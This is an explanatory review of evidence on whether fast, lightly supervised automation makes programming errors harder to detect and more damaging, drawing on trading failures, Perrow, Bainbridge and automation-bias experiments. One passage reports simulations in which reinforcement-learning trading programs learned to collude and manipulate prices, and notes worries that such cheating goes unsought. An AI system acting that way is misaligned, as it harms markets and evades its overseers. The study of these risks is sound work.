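# Does fast automation with little human oversight make programming errors harder to detect and more damaging? Evidence from finance and critical systems

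## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Automation means having a machine carry out a task without a person performing each step. In banking, telecommunications, air travel and many other fields, the machine is now a computer program, which often works faster than anyone can follow. Share trading was automated early. In 2011 John Beddington, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, wrote in his introduction to *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* that high-speed automated trading made up an estimated one-third or more of share trading in the United Kingdom and close to three-quarters in the United States. He wrote that nobody disputed the scale of this trading, but that people disagreed about its risks and benefits.

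A programming error is a fault in code, configuration or machine-read data that makes a system do something its owners did not intend. An error may do damage as soon as the program starts, or it may be latent, which means it has no effect on the running system until a particular input or change triggers it. For example, a program with room for only four digits before the decimal point will record every share price correctly until a share reaches $10,000.

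Many people have argued that as computers get faster and people supervise them less, programming errors become harder to catch and do more harm before anyone stops them.

"Human oversight" can mean that a person approves each action before it happens, as a bank manager does with a large transfer, or that the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Approval limits speed because the system has to wait for an answer, so a firm that wants to trade in milliseconds has to rely on watching instead of approving each order. People still make many decisions about such a system. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago (2010) pointed out that people develop and test trading programs, switch them on and off, and choose who has access to them.

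### Four claims inside one argument

The argument bundles together several claims that could be true or false separately:

- Errors take longer to notice. The quantity to measure is the time to detect, which runs from the first harmful action to the moment when someone or something recognises a fault.
- A faulty system does more harm in each minute that it runs, because it acts more often.
- The harm spreads further, to other machines, firms or markets.
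- People can no longer intervene in time. Here the relevant quantity is the time to stop, from detection to the end of the harmful actions. (Repairing the damage may take much longer.)

An error that is easy to detect can still do more damage than one that is hard to detect. A program that sends ten thousand wrong orders a minute does far more damage per minute than a clerk who enters two wrong orders a day. But the program also causes far more disruption, so someone may notice it within minutes, whereas the clerk's mistakes could stay in the ledger until the end of the month. Speed might therefore shorten the time to detection and still increase the number of wrong actions made by then. A huge loss is evidence of damage, but on its own it provides very little evidence about whether the error was hard to notice.

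The rival claim is that automation should produce fewer errors and end many of them sooner. A program does not mistype a number or get tired. It can check every order and halt itself within milliseconds of crossing a limit, before a supervisor could read the first warning. Some evidence on markets points in this direction. In algorithmic trading, a program decides when, where or how to send orders. The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, concluded that such trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions. It added that some types may make periods of unusual stress worse. Market quality means things like the ease of buying or selling, so the finding is only indirect evidence about programming errors.

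Automation might make errors rarer but each remaining error more damaging. If so, the total harm would depend on which effect is larger. Neither evidence that machines make fewer errors than people nor a single spectacular failure would therefore settle the argument.

### The argument from 1960 to the present

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the timing problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), decades before computers traded shares. He conceded that machines do a limited range of tasks much faster and more precisely than people. But he warned that people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished, when criticism is useless. They may also see the trouble earlier but react too slowly, like a driver who cannot stop the car before it hits a wall.

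Wiener thought that the operator of a fast machine could lack the information needed to stop it in time. The off switch works, but the machine processes its data faster than the operator can follow, so "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a nervous disorder in which a patient with sound muscles can be unable to stand because he gets no reliable signal about the position of his own body. On this account, a kill switch, a control that halts all of a system's activity at once, can prevent damage only if the operator recognizes in time that something is wrong.

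Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner goes bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is too fast only relative to the owner, because bottles accumulate faster than news about sales reaches him. Wiener held that such problems arise whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales. The example is a little awkward as a case of programming error, since the factory runs exactly as instructed and the instruction was a bad one. Wiener's main subject was machines that learn, such as the checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He proposed a mechanism and illustrated it with fables and thought experiments, but gave no data on how often it operates.

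Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in *Science* that September that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that nobody put in (quoted in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). This is a fair objection to the idea that machines have wills of their own, but it doesn't answer the timing argument, because a programming error is something a person put in. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) later judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and that the computer had contributed greatly to human progress. He was judging automation as a whole, however, and a technology can do great good overall while its rare failures become more damaging.

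By 2010 people were applying the argument to finance, particularly to high-frequency trading, which is algorithmic trading that depends on reacting in milliseconds or less and holds positions only briefly. In March 2010 the Chicago Fed warned that high-frequency trading could generate errors and losses far faster, and on a far larger scale, than trading on an exchange floor or by people at screens. In May, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash.

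Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million through a software failure in 2012. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the SEC found that, "in the absence of appropriate controls", the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". People often drop the condition about controls when they repeat this finding, but the SEC blamed speed without checks, not speed alone. The finding concerns the size of the damage and does not suggest that fast errors are harder to notice. The order also contains a small piece of evidence for the rival claim. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one of its trading groups, which stopped their trading when they exceeded profit-and-loss limits.

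In 2017, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, gave a broader warning, reported in *The Financial World of AI* (Davey, 2017). He argued that autonomous trading agents (programs that decide for themselves what to trade) are hard to control because they respond at unprecedented speed, are easy to copy on a large scale, act independently and adapt to their surroundings. Copying can spread harm, because a firm that runs the same program in many markets also runs any fault in it in all of them. Adaptation can make errors harder to detect, because when a program has learned its behaviour, programmers have no written description of what it should do to compare with what it does.

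Wellman worried most about market manipulation, for example spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade against them. A firm has an urgent reason to look for a programming error that loses money, but it may have no reason to look for a program that has learned to cheat, because the cheating makes money. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) described simulations in which reinforcement-learning algorithms, programs that learn by trial and reward, found ways to collude and even to manipulate prices. Such simulations show that this behaviour is possible, but they can't show how common it is in real markets.

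### How an order reaches the market, and how new software reaches the machines

Most of the trading failures in the public record began between a customer and an exchange. According to the SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013), when a customer buys shares online, the order goes to a broker rather than directly to the market, and the broker chooses where to send it. The broker may pick the exchange that lists the share, another exchange, an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, or a market maker, which is a firm that stands ready to buy or sell at publicly quoted prices. The broker may also fill the order from its own shares.

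At a large broker, a program called an order router makes this choice. It receives a "parent" order and sends out one or more "child" orders, depending on what the markets offer. Suppose a customer wants to buy 5,000 shares and no single market offers more than 2,000 at a good price. The router sends child orders to several markets, adds up the shares it has bought, and stops when the total reaches 5,000.

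The broker can install automatic checks at several points on this path. A check that can block an order before it reaches the market is called a pre-trade control. If the only checks come before the router, they test the parent order but miss anything that goes wrong inside the router. The last useful place for a check is the point where child orders leave for the market. After that, events move very quickly. Wellman's 2016 talk on trading algorithms, *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, gave the example of a New York trader who splits an order among exchanges in New Jersey. High-frequency firms see the first piece arrive and race to the other exchanges, all in about 200 microseconds, roughly a thousandth of the time a person needs to react to a flash of light.

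Programmers write a new version of the software and test it on machines that have no connection to live trading. Technicians then copy it to the production servers, which handle the live trading. Usually several servers share the load, and they all need the same version. Knight's router ran on eight servers, and the SEC found that technicians installed the new code on a limited number of them on successive days. A careful firm can use a staged rollout, releasing the change to a small share of machines first and to more only if nothing breaks. Settings in the program, often called flags, determine which parts of the code run. Unused old code stays on a server until somebody deletes it.

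An error can enter when a programmer writes the code, when a technician copies it, or when someone changes a setting or a data file months later. Testing before release mainly guards against errors made in writing the code.

### What a fair test would need

To settle the question, a researcher would compare two groups of systems that do similar work, one fast and lightly supervised, the other slower or more closely supervised. She would count errors per unit of work, such as per million orders, because a broker that sends a thousand times as many orders can make more mistakes even with a much more reliable process. For each error she would record how long it took to detect, how long it took to stop and the damage it caused. Ideally speed and supervision would vary separately, but a firm that automates often increases speed and cuts supervision in the same project, which makes it hard to tell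 which change caused any problems that follow. The SEC's condition adds another variable, the quality of automatic checks, since a fast system with good checks may have more in common with a slow system than with a fast one that lacks them.

She would also need to know about the errors that caused no harm, which the public record covers least well. Investigators write long reports about expensive failures, but when a pre-trade control blocks a bad order, the only trace may be a line in a private log. Suppose a thousand faults occur in a year and automatic checks stop 999 of them within a second. The public will hear about the remaining one, and anyone who relies on published cases will conclude that automatic checks don't work.

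In October 2011, Knight tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using the test data when trading began on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC described this error in one paragraph of an order about a later loss some sixty times as large. Without that later loss, there would probably be no such official account of the smaller one.

Incident reports also leave out errors that nobody has discovered. A fault that shaves a fraction of a cent off every customer's price might never come to light, and we can't tell from the discovered errors how many remain. Incident reports therefore probably exaggerate the cost of a typical error and may understate how hard errors are to find. Trading firms could fill some of these gaps from their own logs, but Wellman described their specific methods and practices as highly secretive.

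No single kind of evidence avoids all these problems. Formal models can show that certain assumptions about speed and delay lead to greater damage, but someone still has to check those assumptions. Experiments on people who supervise automatic systems come closest to isolating a cause, because the experimenter decides who watches what, but laboratory volunteers have less at stake than traders or pilots. Surveys and inspections show which controls firms have, but reveal much less about whether those controls work when something goes wrong. Outage reports by a company's own engineers often give times to the minute, so they are valuable for measuring how long a failure took to detect and stop, but companies choose which outages to write up. The record of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a series of actions, covers only a few years, and the agents have changed a great deal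 in that time.

Official findings give the most detailed evidence about a single case, because regulators can demand documents that journalists never see. Their accounts can differ greatly. Davey attributed Knight's loss to testing software that the firm had switched on by accident, while the SEC traced it to a discontinued trading function still present on a live server. But no court tested the SEC's findings, because Knight settled without admitting or denying most of them.

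Market data, by contrast, include every sudden price movement, whether or not it made the news. This removes much of the selection problem, but the data don't record causes. In his 2016 talk, Wellman cited a study in which Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 ultrafast extreme price events over five years and attributed them to trading programs reacting to one another. He then presented a rival explanation, that the events came from a type of order that lets a trader override the usual rule for routing orders to the best available price.

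## Why fast, unattended systems should fail more expensively

The damage from one programming error depends on how often the faulty system acts, how much each wrong action costs and how long the system keeps going:

damage = harmful actions per minute × average harm per action × (minutes to detect + minutes to stop)

Speed raises the first number but may shorten the time to detect, so the result depends on the figures.

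In this invented example, a brokerage buys shares when its customers asked it to sell, and each wrong order costs $10 to correct. A clerk making this mistake handles one order a minute. His supervisor finds the problem six hours later, when she checks the day's work, and takes five minutes to stop him. A program making the same mistake sends 1,000 orders a minute. Customer complaints alert the staff after 15 minutes, but they need another 15 to work out which program is responsible and shut it down. If the program has an automatic limit that halts it when its losses reach $2,000, it reaches the limit in 12 seconds and stops one second later.

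| | Wrong orders per minute | Time to detect | Time to stop | Wrong orders in total | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clerk | 1 | 6 hours | 5 minutes | 365 | $3,650 |
| Unattended program | 1,000 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 30,000 | $300,000 |
| Program with automatic limit | 1,000 | 12 seconds | 1 second | about 217 | about $2,170 |

People noticed the unattended program's error 24 times sooner than the clerk's, but the program's error still did 82 times as much damage. With the limit, the same program did less damage than the clerk.

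The table compares single errors, but their frequency matters too. A clerk who makes such a mistake 20 times a year costs the firm $73,000. The unattended program costs more than that if it fails more than about once every four years. Per order, though, the program is far cheaper even if it fails every year. In 250 eight-hour working days, the clerk handles 120,000 orders and loses an average of 61 cents on each, while the program handles 120 million and loses a quarter of a cent on each. A firm might sensibly accept this if it can absorb an occasional loss of $300,000, but a firm with $200,000 in the bank can't absorb even one.

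The damage also depends on what prompts someone to notice the error. If people notice when losses reach $150,000, a program that runs twice as fast reaches that amount in half the time, and the damage before detection stays the same. Greater speed adds to the damage only afterwards, while the staff are trying to stop the program. The 15 minutes they need cost $150,000 at 1,000 orders a minute and $1.5 million at 10,000. But if people find errors on a schedule, for example when they reconcile the accounts each evening, doubling the speed also doubles the damage before detection.

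### When the harm grows or spreads

The fixed cost of $10 per wrong order used so far is optimistic for a market, because a program that keeps buying pushes up the price it pays. Suppose instead that the first wrong order costs $10 and each later one costs one cent more than the one before. The clerk's 365 orders then cost about $4,300, less than a fifth more than before. The unattended program's 30,000 orders cost $4.8 million, sixteen times as much as before. For large errors, the damage grows roughly with the square of the number of wrong orders, so stopping the program in half the time would cut the loss to about $1.3 million, just over a quarter.

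Harm can also level off as an error repeats. For example, sending a customer the same mistaken letter a hundred times does little more harm than sending it twice.

An error can spread as well, when one failed system disables others and those disable more. The important number is how many further parts each failed part disables on average. If it is below one, the failure dies out. At 0.5, a single failure leads to an average of two failed parts in total, including the original, and at 0.9 it leads to ten. If the number is above one, the failure tends to grow until it runs out of parts or someone cuts the connections. At two, the tenth round of failures alone takes out 1,024 parts. (These are averages, and a failure that could have spread may fizzle out by luck.)

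Speed can push the average number of parts that each failed part disables above one. Suppose a failed part will disable two others after ten minutes unless engineers disconnect it first, which they manage in 60 percent of cases. Each failed part then disables 0.8 others on average, and a typical failure stays small, with five failed parts on average. If the same fault spreads through the same connections in ten seconds, the engineers disconnect nothing, each failed part disables two others, and the failure grows.

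### Perrow's normal accidents

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory about systems that leave people too little time to disconnect things. He summarised it in *Accidents, Normal*.

Perrow started from the premise that designs, equipment, procedures and operators all fail sometimes. Engineers therefore add alarms, buffers and spare parts, but occasionally two or more small failures combine in a way that no designer foresaw and no training covered. Perrow called systems in which this can happen complexly interactive. They have many feedback loops, parts that serve several functions, and instruments that show operators the system's state only indirectly. In such a system, combined failures can get past the safeguards and confuse the operators. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning that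 one part's failure reaches others quickly and leaves little slack to intervene, the failure spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow called the result a normal accident. He thought that a system with both properties would eventually have one, though such accidents may be very rare.

Four things failed at Three Mile Island. Three had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures by itself. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow thought the whole core could have melted if a newcomer had not arrived about two hours into the accident and seen what was happening.

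In the formula, complex interactions lengthen the time to detect, because people can't make sense of what they see. Tight coupling lets the failure reach more parts and do more harm in that time. Perrow thought a system needed both to be prone to normal accidents. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so the cause of a failure is easy to see.

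Most programming errors would not cause a normal accident by this definition. If a wrong figure in a price file makes a program lose money, that is what Perrow called a component failure accident, which he considered preventable and far more common. He denied that the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez disasters were normal accidents, because in each case people had made large, avoidable mistakes. A programming error fits his theory only when it combines with another small failure in a way nobody expected.

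Perrow also described a dilemma that applies to any automatic safeguard. Tight coupling requires an immediate response from the centre, but complex interactions require decisions by the people closest to the trouble, who are most likely to understand it. An automatic limit responds quickly, but its designer had to choose the rule without having seen the failure.

Perrow was less pessimistic about failures that spread between systems. Before 2000, many people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail together and bring each other down. Many did fail, including cash machines, credit card systems and power plant equipment, but the failures stayed isolated. He gave much of the credit to repairs people had made beforehand, and also concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

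*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) disputes the evidence for Perrow's theory. Perrow placed aircraft and nuclear weapons among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Mining, which he placed much lower, has always been dangerous. Perrow had admitted in a footnote that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular. He later cited a study of petroleum plants by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling directly and supported his theory.

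Leveson and colleagues accepted that complexity and coupling make a design riskier, but objected that Perrow treated these as properties of whole industries, when engineers choose them for each design. They argued that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors with limited, controlled handovers and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller could correct a mistake before it caused harm. People who build fast computer systems can also choose to build in slack, but this usually makes a system somewhat less efficient.

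### Why the error might also be harder to notice

Leveson and colleagues agreed with Perrow that complex systems are more likely to contain undetected design errors, because nobody can fully analyse or test such a system before using it. Many of these errors are latent, in code that runs only in unusual circumstances. If one order in a million triggers a latent error, the clerk in the example would take about eight years to reach it, and the program less than 17 hours. Speed therefore exposes some latent errors early, perhaps during a trial. But it does not hasten the discovery of an error that only a leap year or a market panic will trigger, and by the time one appears, the programmers who wrote the code may have left.

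Running identical copies of a program removes another source of warning. If three independent machines each give a wrong answer once in a thousand cases, all three will be wrong together about once in a billion, and staff can treat any disagreement as a sign that something is wrong. If the machines share the same faulty program, all three will give the same wrong answer once in a thousand cases. Leveson and colleagues gave a mechanical example, the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints had a second rubber seal in case the first one failed. The first seal's failure led to the second's, and having a spare had made managers more confident about launching in cold weather.

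In *Driverless Finance*, the law professor Hilary Allen (2020) extended this worry to whole markets. If many firms delegate their decisions to a few algorithms, they may all make the same mistake at once. Allen said she was presenting the dangers and leaving others to describe the benefits. She also noted that the newer algorithm-driven businesses had not yet faced a crisis, so her argument was about what could happen.

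Alarms also become less useful as volume grows. Suppose a check wrongly flags one good order in 10,000. The clerk, with 480 orders a day, sets off about one false alarm a month, which his supervisor will look into. The program sets off 48 a day. Unless the firm makes the check much more precise, somebody will start dismissing alarms without reading them and will eventually dismiss a real one.

Automatic monitoring is most problematic when the monitor shares the fault it should detect. Suppose the brokerage's automatic limit calculates losses from the same corrupted price file that the trading program uses. The calculated loss stays at zero, so the limit never trips. If the staff have also stopped watching closely because they trust the limit, they might take two hours to notice the problem instead of 15 minutes. If stopping the program takes another 15 minutes, the loss at the original $10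 an order would be $1.35 million, more than four times the loss without any limit.

Automation also helps people find errors because computers keep records. *Impersonal efficiency and the dangers of a fully automated securities exchange* (2011), a review by four sociologists of finance for the British government's Foresight project, listed better surveillance among the benefits of electronic trading, since every trade leaves an audit trail. A clerk who misheard a telephone order might have left no trace. But someone has to read the trail, and the review also warned that each participant sees only a small part of an automated market.

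### Bainbridge's ironies

In a firm without automatic checks, a person has to detect the error. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes this harder. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical production, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and based her argument on earlier studies rather than a new experiment.

Bainbridge's argument begins with designers who see human operators as unreliable and try to eliminate them. This makes the designers' own errors a major source of trouble. She could give no figures on this because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish them. Operators are also left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, so they end up watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

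Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting smoothly with very few adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like a novice, and he has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. He also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but someone who has to act at once doesn't have time to do so.

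Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. More fundamentally, if a firm installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the firm automated the decision because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why that judgment should prevail.

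She also noticed that a control system can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a tank leaks and an automatic valve lets in more liquid to keep the level steady, the level gauge will look normal until the valve is fully open. By then the leak may be large. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to warn about unusual behaviour even while the output looked right.

Bainbridge is sometimes cited as an argument for putting humans back in control, but she wrote that a failure that develops within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the possible damage is unacceptable, she argued, nobody should build the system. Where a person must check each decision, the computer has to work at a pace and by a method the person can follow, which gives up some of the benefit of using a computer. Her last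 irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators almost never get to practise on a real failure.

*Flying by the seat of their pants* (Baxter and Cartlidge, 2013) applied her argument to high-frequency trading. A person takes about 150 to 200 milliseconds to respond to a simple light or sound, and at the time the fastest trades took about 10 microseconds. A system could therefore make 15,000 to 20,000 trades, one after another, before a trader reacted at all, let alone worked out what was wrong. Trading also has few of the bottlenecks that give operators some time in other systems. Baxter and Cartlidge pointed out that physics and chemistry limit how fast things happen in a chemical plant, and that aircraft have to queue for a small number of runways.

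They also described a March 2012 experiment in which Cartlidge and a colleague, Cliff, had people trade with software robots on a very simple simulated exchange. In some sessions the robots acted within 100 milliseconds, faster than a person can respond. In others the experimenters slowed them to something like human speed, with delays of up to ten seconds. Cartlidge and Cliff wanted to know whether fast robots would trade mostly with one another. When the robots were fast, people and robots traded with each other less than they would have in a fully mixed market. This separation was weaker when the robots were slow.

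The experimenters had also accidentally introduced a bug that made the robots trade at prices far from the market's natural level. Even in such a simple market, nobody noticed the bug until extensive analysis after trading had ended. This is more direct evidence about detection than anything in Perrow or Bainbridge, but a single unplanned bug can't show whether people would have caught the same bug in a market without fast robots.

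### The reply from organisations that rarely fail

By the mid-1980s, most studies of organisations that did hazardous technical work under tight coupling and time pressure had concluded that they would fail spectacularly sooner or later. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) challenged this view with a study of flight operations on American aircraft carriers. Researchers in this tradition also studied air traffic control and power grid management to learn how such organisations could operate for years with so few serious accidents.

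They attributed the record to the habits of people in these organisations, who look for small failures and report them, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations and prepare to recover from surprises. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank. These habits should shorten both the time to detect and the time to stop in the formula. They should also uncover some latent errors before anything triggers them.

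Leveson and colleagues thought this research had the same flaw as Perrow's. Most of the systems it praised were not tightly coupled by an engineer's definition. Air traffic control has rules that keep space between aircraft, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The good record may therefore show only that slack helps prevent accidents. The research also had a selection problem. The opening chapter of *Organizing for Reliability*, a later collection that Roberts co-edited, conceded that the original studies had looked at parts of larger organisations that did not necessarily represent the whole. Flight operations, for example, are only one of many complex jobs on a carrier, which also has to feed and house 6,000 people.

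The sociologists Bo Hee Min and Christian Borch extended the debate to finance in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (2022). They drew on 189 interviews at 141 institutions and on fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that used machine learning to trade futures on a Chicago exchange. They concluded that automated markets have both of Perrow's properties. Thousands of participants with different strategies interact in ways nobody can predict. Their programs monitor the same lists of orders and respond within microseconds, so a price change on one exchange quickly reaches the others.

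They found the habits of high-reliability organisations at Tyler Capital, and one incident tested those habits. The firm's network provider ran two transatlantic cables far apart so that no single accident would cut both, but in February 2017 a ship dragging its anchor did. The trading program ran on a server next to the exchange's computers near Chicago, so it kept working perfectly, but the staff in London lost their high-speed view of its orders and received an automatic alert. The head of trading tried a slower monitoring tool, decided that it wasn't good enough, and used the kill switch because the firm could no longer see whether the program was working properly.

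This took almost 30 minutes from the alert, as long as the unattended program in the invented example ran in total. Min and Borch called this slow for algorithmic trading, though they expected that most firms would have responded faster to a failure of the trading program itself. Tyler Capital had gone further with these practices than most of its competitors. If a firm like this needs half an hour, good habits alone won't contain an error that does its damage in seconds. Min and Borch suggested that automated markets would need automatic responses as well as fast human ones.

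They also found that a precaution can protect a firm and still harm the market. A stop-loss order limits the owner's loss by automatically selling a holding when its price falls to a set level. But the sale lowers the price a little further, which may trigger another firm's stop-loss order and lower it again. The orders stay hidden until they trigger, so nobody can see how many are waiting. If each triggered order triggers more than one other on average, the spreading condition described earlier is met and the fall sustains itself. Automatic pauses can have a similar effect, because a firm that stops trading leaves one fewer buyer in a falling market. The $2,170 in the table covers only the brokerage's own loss, but a thousand firms with the same limit could greatly harm one another.

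Min and Borch also noticed a gap in both theories. Perrow and his opponents mostly studied a plant or a ship as a self-contained unit, but a trading firm's main dangers may come from other firms. Most of the organisations that high-reliability researchers admired were public bodies with little competition, whereas a trading firm that slows down to be safe may lose business to one that doesn't.

### What should happen if the theory is right

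These arguments imply that, among systems that rely on people to stop them, faster systems should do more damage per failure. An automatic check that doesn't depend on the faulty part should shrink the difference or reverse it. The theory would be wrong about damage if fast systems without such checks did no more damage per failure than slow ones doing similar work, and the formula would be missing something important if the checks made no difference.

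Obvious errors should come to light sooner in fast systems and subtle ones later, particularly if the subtle errors also corrupt the data that the monitors use. This prediction is narrower than the popular claim that automation hides errors. It would count against Bainbridge's argument if people who only watch a system noticed its faults as quickly as people who operate it, or took over just as well after months without practice.

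Predictions about how far failures spread are the hardest to test. Leveson and colleagues complained that each side could find support in whatever happened, since Perrow's supporters could cite a plane crash and his opponents could cite a falling crash rate. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure coupling before looking at the accident record, for example by timing how long a failed part takes to affect the next one and counting how often staff disconnect it first. If failures spread just as far in loosely coupled systems as in tightly coupled ones, Perrow was wrong about coupling.

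## Experiments on people who supervise automatic systems

If Bainbridge was right, people who only watch an automatic system should notice fewer of its faults than people who do the work themselves. Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly with students using simplified flight simulators.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka directly compared people working with and without an automated aid. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges for readings in the red zone, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six occasions. Skitka told this group that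 the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41 percent. Those without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Only one student followed none, and 23 percent followed all six.

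Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on what a machine reports and to discount evidence against it. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they follow the machine's bad advice.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But more than half of the aided students' mistakes fell on the 12 events that the aid got wrong. Such an aid would suit an airline that cares about the total number of mistakes, but not anybody who relies on the human to catch the machine's faults.

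Skitka then tested some remedies on another 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for watching the instruments, though the "co-pilot" also had multiplication problems to do. The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the people working alone, about 1.85 of six. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify every instruction. Students who had automation bias explained to them beforehand followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the explanation did not reduce the number of events they missed.

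This makes sense because people who have been warned about bad advice can check advice when it appears, but they have nothing to check when the aid misses an event. Many programming errors also produce no alert, since a program that misreads its data will usually report that everything is normal.

### How steady automation dulls attention

People also become worse at monitoring a system that behaves predictably. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults followed a target with a joystick and managed an aircraft's fuel while a program monitored four gauges. Each ten-minute period contained 16 malfunctions. The program corrected most of them, and the participants had ten seconds to catch each one it missed.

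For half the participants, the program's performance was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every period for some of them, and nine for the others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. The two groups had detected malfunctions about equally well while practicing without the program, and they did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes of the experiment. After that, the group with the varying program was soon catching more than 80 percent of the malfunctions that the program missed, while the other group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the program off. The group that had seen constant performance improved, but still detected fewer malfunctions than the other group.

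The experimenters were surprised that people grew as inattentive to the constant program when it caught nine malfunctions as when it caught 14. People stopped watching closely even when the program missed almost half of the malfunctions, as long as it kept missing the same number. This is awkward for engineers, who normally try to make a system perform consistently.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments in which 40 people supervised a program that monitored gauges. When people also had other tasks, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at detecting the program's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. The researchers called this automation-induced complacency, meaning that people monitor a system less carefully because they assume it is working. When watching the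 gauges was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability varied.

The 1993 results therefore show only that people gradually stop monitoring a machine when they have other work to do. A firm could employ somebody whose only job is to watch, but the sessions lasted 30 minutes, so they don't show how well that person would watch after six hours. The fault was also easy to see, because a pointer moved away from the middle of its scale. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias among people who examine tissue samples, cited evidence that the bias can also affect people with a single task, possibly because the machine's output is complicated to check.

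### Misplaced trust and lost knowledge

The students in Skitka's experiment followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underestimated how reliable it was. They guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Too much trust in the machine, at least in the ordinary sense, therefore doesn't explain their errors.

The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. (Skitka states the reverse at one point, but her table of correlations shows this pattern.) Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors, and a person can feel this way even while knowing that the aid is fallible.

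The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions that carried an AI label, some of them wrong. People were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if they had a favourable attitude to AI, and also if correcting it took extra work. In the flight simulators, the right response took a single button press. Halting a trading program, calling a colleague and explaining the lost business takes much more effort, so laboratory results may understate how reluctant people are to act on a doubt.

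Inattention and misplaced trust both delay the detection of errors. A third mechanism, the loss of knowledge that worried Bainbridge, mainly affects what happens after detection. Supervisors can lose track of what the system is doing or lose the skill to do its job by hand.

Operators can lose track within minutes, which a short experiment can measure, but manual skill takes longer to fade. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 people alternated between ten minutes of doing three tasks by hand and ten minutes with one of the tasks automated. Parasuraman and colleagues found no lasting loss of performance when participants went back to manual control. This result is mildly reassuring about brief periods of automation, but an experiment with students that ends the same afternoon can show almost nothing about an operator who last ran the plant by hand a year ago. Bainbridge's account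 of how manual skill decays may be plausible, but these laboratory studies support that mechanism less than the other two.

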